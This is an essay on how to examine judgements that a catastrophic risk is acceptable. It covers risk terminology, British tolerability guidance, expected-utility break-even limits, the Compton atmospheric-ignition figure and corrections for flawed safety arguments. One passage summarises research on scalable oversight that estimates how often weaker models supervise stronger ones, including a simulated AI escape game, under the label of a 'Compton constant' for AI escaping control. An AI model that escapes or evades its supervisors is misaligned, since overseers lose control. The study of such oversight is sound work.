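# Philosophical methods for examining judgements of acceptable catastrophic risk

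## What an acceptable-risk verdict consists of

Before a government, laboratory or company starts an activity that carries a small chance of a very large disaster, someone usually concludes that it may take that chance. Physicists at Los Alamos reached such a conclusion before the first nuclear test in 1945, after considering whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory asked a panel of physicists whether its new particle collider could destroy the Earth. NASA's decisions to clear the space shuttle for launch put far fewer lives at stake, but the conclusion had much the same form.

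A verdict is the conclusion of an argument about whether a particular catastrophic risk is acceptable. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, up to human extinction. Most of the argument's premises have nothing to do with measurement, but the verdict can look like a measurement because it often reaches the public as a single number with a description such as "extremely unlikely" or "vanishingly small". Philosophy of science, which studies how evidence supports a claim, and decision theory, which studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain, both have tools for examining such arguments.

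### Five senses of "risk"

The first obstacle is the word "risk", for which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguished five technical senses in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), illustrating them all with smoking. A risk can be a possible unwanted event, as when a doctor calls lung cancer a risk for smokers. It can be the cause of such an event, as when the doctor calls smoking a health risk. It can be the probability of the event, as in the statement that the risk of smoking shortening a smoker's life is as high as 50 per cent. In professional risk analysis it usually means the statistical expectation value, the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, often the number of deaths. Finally, decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when the chooser knows them only roughly or not at all.

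The expectation-value sense of "risk" entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, as Hansson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Some analysts now regard it as the only correct sense. Mixing it up with probability causes much confusion. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one worker and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people are the same risk if "risk" means probability, but they differ by a factor of a million in expected deaths. An official who calls a danger tiny and a critic who calls it enormous may therefore agree on all the facts and just be using "risk" in different senses.

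Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, people know the probabilities only in textbook cases such as fair dice. Treating any other choice as a decision under risk, in which the probabilities are known, is therefore a simplification. This can be sensible for a valve whose failures engineers have counted for decades, but it is much harder to defend for an event that has never happened. Even when experts supply an exact figure, they may be wrong, and for people who have to rely on them, that possibility may be the dominant part of the danger.

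### Negligible, tolerable, acceptable, accepted

The word "acceptable" is no clearer than "risk". The most careful official attempt to clarify it resulted from a British public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

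On HSE's account, people treat a risk as negligible when, apart from simple precautions, it does not influence what they do. HSE's example is lightning, which has a one in ten million chance of killing any given person each year. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and mean to reduce it further if they can. They find a risk acceptable when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". British regulators turn these attitudes into three tests. The regulator refuses a risk outright if it is too great, and requires no further precautions if it is small enough. The operator must reduce any risk in between to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", weighing the cost of each further reduction. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry, cautions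 that a risk can be tolerable to society as a whole without every person agreeing to have it imposed on them. The scheme is still in force, and in June 2025 HSE was moving it to web pages without intending to change its principles.

HSE says people ignore lightning because the chance of being killed is very low and because lightning generally kills one person at a time. A catastrophic risk can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose an experiment carried a one-in-ten-million chance, each year, of killing all eight billion people. Each person's annual chance of dying from it would equal the chance of being killed by lightning in Britain, and the expected number of deaths, 800 a year, would equal the number of lightning deaths if everyone on Earth faced that rate. Neither figure reflects the difference between deaths that happen one at a time and deaths that happen all at once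 and leave no survivors.

An accepted risk is different from an acceptable one. People may live with a danger because nobody told them about it or because they had no alternative, so the fact that they live with it is poor evidence that they judged it worth running. Gough (1988), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, a survey of the risk literature for New Zealand's environment ministry, concluded that most talk of acceptable risk is really about accepted risk. Gough added that, strictly speaking, "acceptable" describes options rather than risks.

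In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) argues that people choose between courses of action, weighing the risks along with the other consequences, rather than accepting or rejecting a risk in isolation. A driver who thinks an ordinary trip is worth the danger may take a greater risk to pass a slow car, or a smaller one by waiting to drive home until well after the bars have closed, so no single level of risk is the acceptable one. The US Environmental Protection Agency also found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases when it surveyed the health risks that American society faces and the standards that various bodies apply to them. Fischhoff advises against the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because it makes the choice behind the number easy to forget.

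### The parts of a verdict

If a verdict is always a comparison of options, it needs all the parts of a comparison. The table lists seven, using the licensing of a nuclear reactor as the example.

| Part | What it settles | Licensing a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Options and baseline | What the choice is between, and what would happen if nobody took the risky option | Build the reactor, build another kind of plant, or build neither |
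| Outcomes | What may follow from each option | Normal running, a contained fault, a large release of radiation |
| Probabilities | How likely each outcome is | The chance of a large release in a year |
| Standard of proof | How much evidence a claim needs before anyone relies on it | Whether a new safety system counts as reliable before it has a long record |
| Valuation | How good or bad each outcome is, and for whom | Deaths and evacuations against years of electricity |
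| Decision rule | The principle that takes someone from probabilities and values to a choice | Highest expected utility, or a fixed ceiling on the chance of death |
| Authority | Who may decide on behalf of the people at risk | The licensing body, ministers, Parliament |

Published verdicts tend to focus on the probabilities and leave readers to fill in much of the rest. Two people can therefore accept the same estimate and still disagree about the verdict, because they assume different baselines or weigh the outcomes differently.

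The baseline usually includes some danger. HSE points out that there is no "nil risk", and that regulating one danger may replace it with another or shift it onto a later generation. A country that does without the reactor will get its electricity from another source, which has its own hazards.

The standard of proof is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the facts. Hansson describes someone who has carefully checked a revolver, found it empty, and may properly claim to know that it is unloaded. If somebody then points the revolver at that person's head and asks permission to pull the trigger, the person can quite reasonably refuse and start talking of probabilities instead of knowledge. The evidence is the same, but a mistake could now be fatal. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence "inductive risk", and a verdict on catastrophe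 involves a great deal of it.

Valuation requires deciding whose gains and losses count and how to combine them. A conventional cost-benefit analysis adds up benefits and costs across society. Fischhoff objects that small gains to many people can hide a large loss to a few in such a total. He proposes the stricter criterion that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasts a middle-aged worker who chooses to live by the plant gate, for the cheap housing and short commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. A standard based only on the level of risk treats the two alike. Fischhoff's criterion is demanding, and he suggests compromises to make it workable, but it shows how much the choice of valuation can change a verdict when the probabilities stay the same.

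HSE holds that the people who bear the risk, not experts alone, have the authority to make final judgements about tolerability. They do so through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts. This works reasonably well for a power station, but less well for a danger that crosses every border and reaches people not yet born, because no existing institution represents everyone at risk.

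### Expected utility and the break-even probability

The standard decision rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how good or bad an outcome is. It need not be proportional to money. Someone who would exchange a 50 per cent chance of €100 for a certain €30, and no less, assigns €30 half the utility of €100. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With three possible outcomes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as

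p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + p(x₃)·u(x₃),

where p(x) is the probability of an outcome and u(x) its utility.

This rule yields a simple test for catastrophic risks. Take an option with two possible outcomes. If it succeeds, it gains B over the baseline; if it ends in catastrophe, it loses L. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, and set the utility of the baseline at zero. The option does at least as well as the baseline when

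(1 − p)B − pL ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives B − pB − pL ≥ 0, so B ≥ p(B + L), and therefore

p ≤ B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the highest chance of catastrophe at which the option has at least as much expected utility as the baseline. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as success would be good, then L = 1,000 and B = 1, and the break-even probability is 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1 per cent. If it would be a million times as bad, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000,001. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so using the formula doesn't require choosing a unit of utility. A probability of one in ten thousand passes the test at the first ratio but fails at the second, so a small probability isn't enough by itself to settle a verdict.

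The derivation assumed a baseline free of the catastrophe. Suppose instead that the same catastrophe has a probability q under the baseline too. The baseline's expected utility is then −qL, and the condition becomes

p ≤ (B + qL)/(B + L).

With L = 1,000, B = 1 and q = 1 in 1,000, the limit on the option's total risk rises from 1 in 1,001 to 2 in 1,001, or about 1 in 500. The amount of risk the option may add hardly changes, because about half of that total is already present in the baseline. Comparing an option's total risk with a limit calculated for a safe baseline can therefore give the wrong answer.

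Expected utility has serious critics. If deaths count equally and simply add up, the rule forbids a common kind of caution, which is taking special care to avoid large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the rule requires the second, though a cautious person might well prefer the first. The rule can also seem unfair. Given a choice between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing a hundred people to 1 per cent each, it requires exposing the one person, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 1. Both objections concern how people ought to choose. Psychological experiments show that people do not choose as the rule prescribes, but this does not settle whether they should. A verdict may rest on a rival rule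 without anyone having named it. The break-even probability is still useful in that case for measuring how far the verdict departs from expected utility.

### Three ways of reaching a verdict

A calculation of this kind is only one way people decide that a risk is acceptable. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) assessed three methods. In professional judgement, technical experts choose a solution based on their training, experience and professional standards. In bootstrapping, past practice is the guide, so a new technology may be accepted if its risk is no higher than the level society has lived with from older ones. In formal analysis, analysts break the problem into options, probabilities and values, then calculate which option is best. Cost-benefit analysis and the break-even formula are both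 examples of formal analysis.

Institutions mix the three in practice. HSE expects operators to meet established good practice, which is professional judgement written down, whatever the risk estimates. It also publishes comparisons with everyday dangers and uses cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a further precaution is worth its cost.

Fischhoff and colleagues argue that decision-makers face five difficulties whichever approach they take. They must define the problem, and the choice of which options and consequences to consider can determine the answer before any analysis starts. They must establish the facts, often about rare events in complicated systems. They must find out what people value, though many people have never thought about the trade-off in question and have no settled view. They must account for human error, both by operators and by the experts and officials doing the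 assessment. And they have trouble judging how good the resulting decision is. Fischhoff and colleagues rated the three approaches against seven requirements, including logical soundness, practicality, openness to evaluation and political acceptability, and found that none met them all.

Catastrophic risks make each approach harder to use. No expert has seen a civilisation-ending accident and learned from it. Bootstrapping relies on revealed preferences, the values that people's past behaviour seems to express, and Gough observes that it assumes levels of safety accepted in the past are right for the future. Formal analysis has the advantage of making its assumptions visible to critics, but somebody has to supply the values for B, L and p. Gough warns that the experts who produce technical estimates often fail to notice how many value judgements have gone into them.

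### Explanation and justification

Explaining why people reached a verdict is different from showing that the verdict was justified. The explanation is historical or psychological. It covers who took part, what they had read, what they stood to lose and how the question came to them, and minutes and memoirs are the natural evidence for it. Whether the verdict was justified depends on whether the evidence and values available at the time supported it, which has to be judged by assessing the argument.

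Whether a verdict is correct and why people reached it are separate questions. A committee under heavy pressure to approve a launch may approve one that was in fact safe enough, and a careful, disinterested panel may get the physics wrong. Rejecting a conclusion merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. An author's motives are irrelevant if outsiders can check the calculation themselves, but they matter when outsiders have to take the figure on trust. If outsiders have only an expert's word that the probability is below one in a million, they have good reason to ask what would have happened to that expert for giving a higher number.

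A good outcome does not justify the decision that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a single very heavy transport. The people responsible decide not to reinforce it, and the load crosses safely. Few would say that they decided well. Judging a decision by its outcome is especially tempting with catastrophic risks, because everyone who looks back on such a verdict lives in a world where the worst did not happen.

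An examiner first reconstructs the argument from the record, then tests the stated probability and looks for value judgements in the standard of proof. Next, the examiner considers the decision rule, then the trade-off that the verdict implies and any comparison with risks people already run. The examiner then describes the choice in other ways to see whether the verdict changes, and finally examines how the institution reached the verdict.

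## Reconstructing the argument from the record

Officials and scientists seldom write out a verdict as premises followed by a conclusion. They leave minutes, interviews and technical reports that each contain part of the reasoning, and some of the reasoning goes unrecorded. Argument analysis turns this material into explicit arguments that a critic can check. Hansson and the philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn collected methods for doing so in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* (2016), a book on public decisions under uncertainty. Its chapter *Analysing practical argumentation* (Brun and Betz, 2016) describes how to reconstruct an argument. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a good test of the method because the record is short and contradictory.

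### From texts to premises

The examiner first collects the texts, noting who wrote each one and how long after the event, and then identifies the conclusion. Brun and Betz advise beginning with a rough summary of the argument in one's own words, because premises are easier to find once one knows what they are supposed to support. Words such as "therefore" and "because" are useful but unreliable clues, since any sentence can be a premise if it has the right role in the argument. The examiner then deletes digressions and rhetoric, rewrites each remaining claim as a sentence that makes sense by itself, and gives every term a single meaning. Subscripts can distinguish different uses of the same word, such as "risk₁" for a known probability and "risk₂" for an unwanted event.

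An argument taken from the record usually still has an unstated premise or conclusion. Philosophers call such an argument an enthymeme. In arguments about what to do, the unstated premise is often normative, which means it concerns what people ought to do or may do. Brun and Betz point out that, with some technical exceptions, no valid argument reaches a normative conclusion from purely descriptive premises. For example, "The chance of disaster is one in a million" does not entail that anybody may take that chance.

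One of their examples is a passage from a debating handbook that rejects nuclear power as "simply not worth the risk" and mentions Chernobyl and radioactive waste. To make this a valid argument, they add the premise that nobody should implement any measure that poses severe environmental and health risks to current and future generations. Once stated, the premise is easy to challenge, because it would also rule out many coal-fired power stations.

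To find a missing premise, one can start from what Brun and Betz call the logical minimum, a sentence of the form "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". Adding it always makes the argument valid, but it can be too narrow to explain anything. For example, "If the chance of ignition is below three in a million, the project may continue" doesn't explain why that figure matters or what the project is for. A better candidate is a general principle that covers the case. Brun and Betz list several, including maximising expected utility and choosing the option with the least bad worst case. They offer these as candidates to test against the text, without endorsing any of them.

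The examiner has to balance accuracy against charity when reconstructing an argument. Accuracy requires the reconstruction to fit the author's words and what is known of the context. Charity requires the examiner to presume that the argument is a good one, and to choose the more favourable reading when two fit the text equally well. Every added premise makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Brun and Betz give no formula for balancing the two standards, and they expect the examiner to move back and forth between reconstructing and evaluating. Sometimes the right conclusion is that the argument was weak, or that nobody can tell what it was meant to show.

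### The record on atmospheric ignition

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview transcribed by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead Los Alamos, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", which satisfied Oppenheimer on his return. Accounts differ on the date of the visit, which Philip Ball, in *Nautilus*, places in July 1943.

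Few outsiders knew of the fear until 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science quotes the main passages in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton tells Buck that enslavement by the Nazis would be better than running "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Near the end, Buck writes that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She adds that the calculated figure was slightly less.

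In that passage, Buck attributes to Compton both a value judgement (the limit of three in a million) and a claim about physics (the figure just below that limit), and the two need separate evidence.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They asked whether a mass of hot air would gain more energy from fusion than it lost. Most of the gain would come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Fast-moving electrons would cause most of the loss by emitting radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that favoured ignition. For example, they assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could supply.

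Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at the highest temperatures, but reaching them would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy through Compton scattering. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They allowed for a distant chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

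Kent (2003) observes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. The report instead gives a safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. If that ratio were 2 at some temperature, ignition would require the true rate of fusion to be more than twice the assumed rate, but the ratio alone does not show how likely such an error is. Obtaining a probability would require estimating how likely errors of each size are, which the three physicists did not attempt.

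The report's date is a further problem for Buck's story. The report was finished a year after the first test, so Compton cannot have relied on it in that form. Bethe maintained that he and his colleagues had settled the question before the test, and David Hawkins's 1947 technical history of the project supports him. Hawkins, whom Ball quotes, described the impossibility of ignition as "assured by science and common sense".

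### Did Compton say it?

Bethe explained the figure in different ways over the years. In 1975 a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and so was still worried when he gave the interview. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

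Bethe blamed Buck in the 1970s and Compton in 2000. He always denied that the number was based on a calculation. Because he had worked on the problem himself, he was a much better witness to whether there was a calculation than to what Compton told a journalist.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. As far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct Buck, though this would have been easy. He also had a strong motive to correct any mistake, because the article made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. AI Impacts adds, in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, that Compton lived until 1962 and was still lecturing in the month before he died, so he had about three years to object.

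How strongly this silence supports Buck's account depends on how likely Compton was to correct a mistake. If he would certainly have let an accurate report stand, and had an even chance of letting an inaccurate one stand, then his silence doubles the odds that Buck was accurate. Someone who started at even odds would end at two to one, which is far from proof. Kent also notes that the article caused no controversy, so Compton had less reason to write in.

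Ball questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. Even if Buck copied those passages, they would still have value as Compton's own words. But the sentence about three in a million is Buck's paraphrase rather than a direct quotation, so it lacks that support unless it also came from the memoir.

AI Impacts infers too much from Compton's silence when it concludes that he probably decided a three-in-a-million chance of extinction was acceptable. His silence is evidence about what he told Buck in 1959, but it is much weaker evidence that he had fixed a limit during the war, and no evidence that anybody calculated a probability just below that limit.

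### Three reconstructions

All three of the following arguments have the same conclusion, that the bomb project may continue. Square brackets mark the normative premise that the examiner has to supply. The first reconstruction follows Buck:

1. The chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the air or the sea is slightly below three in a million.
2. If the Allies stop work, Germany may build the bomb first.
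3. [To prevent that, the Allies may run a chance of ending human life, provided that it is below three in a million.]
4. Therefore, the project may continue.

Another possibility is that no probability came into it:

1. At any temperature a bomb could produce, burning air loses more energy than it gains, so the reaction dies out.
2. If the Allies stop work, Germany may build the bomb first.
3. [When well-established physics rules out a catastrophe, the people in charge may decide as though it could not happen.]
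4. Therefore, the project may continue.

Or Compton may have relied on other people's judgement:

1. The theorists who examined the danger have dismissed it.
2. If the Allies stop work, Germany may build the bomb first.
3. [The director of a project may accept the specialists' judgement of a danger without checking their work.]
4. Therefore, the project may continue.

The argument from a numerical limit is the most accurate reading of Buck's article. Its weak point is the first premise, because the 1946 report gives no such probability and Bethe denied that there was one. The limit also conflicts with Compton's remark about Nazi slavery if he meant it literally, since the remark would then forbid taking any chance of ending mankind. Brun and Betz hold that a coherent position cannot include contradictory statements, so on that reading Compton could not coherently have held both the ban and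 the limit. A charitable reader can take "the chance" to mean "a serious chance", which removes the contradiction without stretching his words much.

The argument from physics has by far the best support as an account of how the theorists at Los Alamos reasoned. The 1946 report, Hawkins's history and Bethe's recollections are all evidence for it. It is less convincing as an account of Compton's reasoning, since Bethe says Compton never saw the calculations.

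The argument from trust explains how Compton could have let the project continue without having seen the theorists' calculations. It can also explain the figure, because a person who has heard only that a danger is remote might well put a number on it years later. But the evidence for this argument is indirect. Neither Buck nor Bethe describes anyone reporting the theorists' answer to Compton, and Bethe thought the matter was never settled in Compton's mind. The argument is still, tentatively, the best available account of Compton's own reasoning. The numerical version is best treated as a description that Compton, or Buck, gave in 1959.

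The choice between these three versions affects what a critic should attack. Compton accepts a definite trade-off between the war and human survival only in the numerical version, so that is the only version in which it makes sense to argue that the limit was too high. The argument from physics depends on the calculation and the standard of proof, and the argument from trust depends on the competence of the theorists. The project's secrecy kept the question among a small number of scientists and officials, so all three versions also need the premise that this group had the right to decide it for everyone else.

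### From three in a million to the "Compton constant"

Later writers changed the number. In an addendum to the Bethe interview, Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives the same version. One in three million is a ninth of Buck's figure of three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times Buck's figure.

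| Account | Figure | Roughly | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck, as quoted by Inside Science | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | The highest chance Compton would accept, with the calculated chance slightly lower |
| Horgan; PC Gamer | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 3,000,000 | The calculated chance |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 33,000 | The calculated chance |

The last column matters more than the arithmetic. Buck's figure was a limit on how much risk to accept, but the later accounts present it only as the result of a calculation. They leave out the normative premise, so a reader learns that the chance was small but not that somebody had to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

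Engels and colleagues, a group at MIT that includes the physicist Max Tegmark, use the story to name their "Compton constant", the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. To study whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, they have language models play games against each other. From the results they estimate how often supervision would succeed when the stronger system leads by 400 points on a rating scale borrowed from chess. The estimates range from 51.7 per cent for a debating game to 9.4 per cent for a simulated escape.

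They do not offer these figures as the Compton constant, but hope that more realistic tests will eventually provide an estimate of it. PC Gamer nevertheless reported that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent likelihood that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. The closest match in the paper is the failure rate of about 90 per cent in two of the four games. As with Buck's figure, others repeated the number without its conditions.

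The paper also considers what happens if supervision has to succeed again and again. Let p be the Compton constant, τ the time between one round of supervision and the next, and suppose that any failure is permanent. The probability of still being in control after time t is then

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

This probability falls to one half after ln(½)/ln(1 − p) rounds, which is between six and seven rounds at p = 10 per cent and about 231,000 at three in a million. The formula applies only if the rounds are independent and have the same odds. That would not hold for igniting the atmosphere, because if one bomb cannot ignite the air, an identical bomb under the same conditions cannot either.

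Tegmark wants companies building superintelligent AI to calculate the constant. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "They have to calculate the percentage." A percentage would supply the descriptive premise of a verdict, but a company would still have to state what percentage is low enough and what benefit would justify the risk. AI Impacts found few attempts to do this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made one, writing that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Because Aaronson states both the limit and the benefit, a critic can argue with them directly.

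### Late reasons and invented premises

Compton's version dates from the 1950s, more than a decade after the decision. People who explain an old decision often give the reasons that justify it best, which may not be the reasons they had at the time. A limit of three in a million makes it look as if Compton set a rule, waited for the calculation and then gave permission. Kent and Ball both trace that rule to Buck's article, and neither cites a wartime document for it.

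Bethe's memories are open to the same doubt. By the time he answered Dudley, three decades of nuclear tests had taken place without igniting the atmosphere, and his phrase "simply impossible" omits the reservations at the end of the 1946 report. But the three physicists had also written "impossible" in their summary, which Inside Science quotes, and Hawkins was almost as definite a year later. Hindsight therefore cannot explain all of Bethe's confidence.

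*The Problem of Missing Premises* warns of a different danger in charity, that analysts who add premises generously will find few fallacies in everyday arguments. In Compton's case, an analyst might be tempted to add that if physics allowed a bomb to ignite the atmosphere, a German bomb could have done it too, so the baseline would have carried some of the same danger. This is a good argument, but none of these accounts attributes it to Compton. His remark about Nazi slavery even suggests that he thought otherwise, since it presents a Nazi victory as the alternative to running the risk.

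Whether to include the premise about the German bomb depends on the purpose. *A Dialogic Exercise* distinguishes inquiring into a subject, where one may strengthen an argument freely, from assessing one person's argument, where one must consider what that person probably knew and believed. The premise therefore belongs in an inquiry into whether the project was justified, but not in an assessment of how well Compton reasoned. In *Enthymemes*, Paglieri and Woods (2010) also give charity a smaller role than usual and put more weight on parsimony when filling gaps in an argument.

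Levi's more basic objection, in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, is that requiring analysts to restate an argument as premises and a conclusion makes them neglect its rhetorical context. Buck was writing for the readers of a Sunday supplement, and "three in one million" may have been just a vivid way of saying "hardly any chance at all". Written as a numbered premise, it becomes an exact threshold that Compton may never have had in mind. The practical remedy is to keep the original wording next to the reconstruction, so readers can see how much the examiner has added.

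## Testing the stated probability

A calculated probability of catastrophe is right only if the theories, simplifying assumptions and arithmetic behind it are all good enough. People rarely state this condition when they publish the number. Buck didn't state it with "three in one million", and Bethe didn't when he called igniting the atmosphere impossible. An examiner who finds a probability among the premises should add the condition and ask how likely it is to fail.

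### What the number is conditional on

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Among a billion arguments that all looked sound, many would have hidden flaws, so the chance that the report's argument is flawed may be much larger than one in a billion.

Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the safety argument is sound. The report supplies P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but the reader wants to know P(X). If the catastrophe occurs, the argument is either sound or unsound, and it cannot be both, so

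P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A)P(A), and the other term expands in the same way. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The formula gives

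P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Calling the event impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, which removes the first term and leaves the second as it was.

The correction makes little difference to ordinary risks. It might raise a risk of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, but the same addition would double a risk of 0.001 per cent.

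In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10 per cent have one of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model accepts a risk of up to about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the certified figure. Strigini also describes a remedy, the "backup claim". Engineers might be able to show that the accident probability would be at most 10⁻⁴ even if their main claim were wrong. If that backup claim were certain to hold, the passenger's maximum risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

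### Theory, model and calculation

Asking where a safety argument might be flawed helps us estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues divide such an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity, then builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, deciding which other planets to ignore, and then does the calculation. The theory and model need only be adequate, which means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many problems, but not for describing the behaviour of electrons in atoms.

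If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The model's term is conditional on the theory because the two can fail together. Suppose the theory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, the model 1 in 100 and the calculation 1 in 1,000. P(A) would then be about 0.988, leaving a 1.2 per cent chance of a flaw, mostly from the model.

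Nobody has reliable statistics on arithmetic mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues turn to hospitals, where a miscalculated dose can kill a patient. Across several studies, staff made errors in roughly 5 per cent of drug administrations. Between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1 to 2 per cent of all administrations involved a dose error. Risk analysts probably do better, and Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. However, a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in about 11 per cent of statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88 per cent of them.

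"Probing the Improbable" cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, as a failure of a model. The designers at Los Alamos understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that produced most of the bomb's energy. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the way heat flows out of the planet, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within.

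Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often whole arguments are flawed. Journals in MEDLINE, a biomedical database, had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, though they accept that the rate may be lower in the hard sciences.

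These rates are only loosely relevant to a safety report on a famous machine, which is checked far more than an ordinary paper. They also include errors that would not change a paper's conclusion. For example, the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition deliberately overstated the energy from each reaction, so a small error elsewhere might not have changed their conclusion. An examiner should either count only the errors that could overturn the conclusion or allow for the harmless ones by lowering P(X|not A).

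### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that the collisions could cause three kinds of disaster. The first was vacuum decay, in which space would tip into a lower-energy state that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path. The second was the creation of a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The third was a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth.

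The main reassurance is that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that often have energies no collider can reach. For the earlier Brookhaven collider, three physicists used a version of this argument to set an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation on the strangelet danger. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the reasoning. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound.

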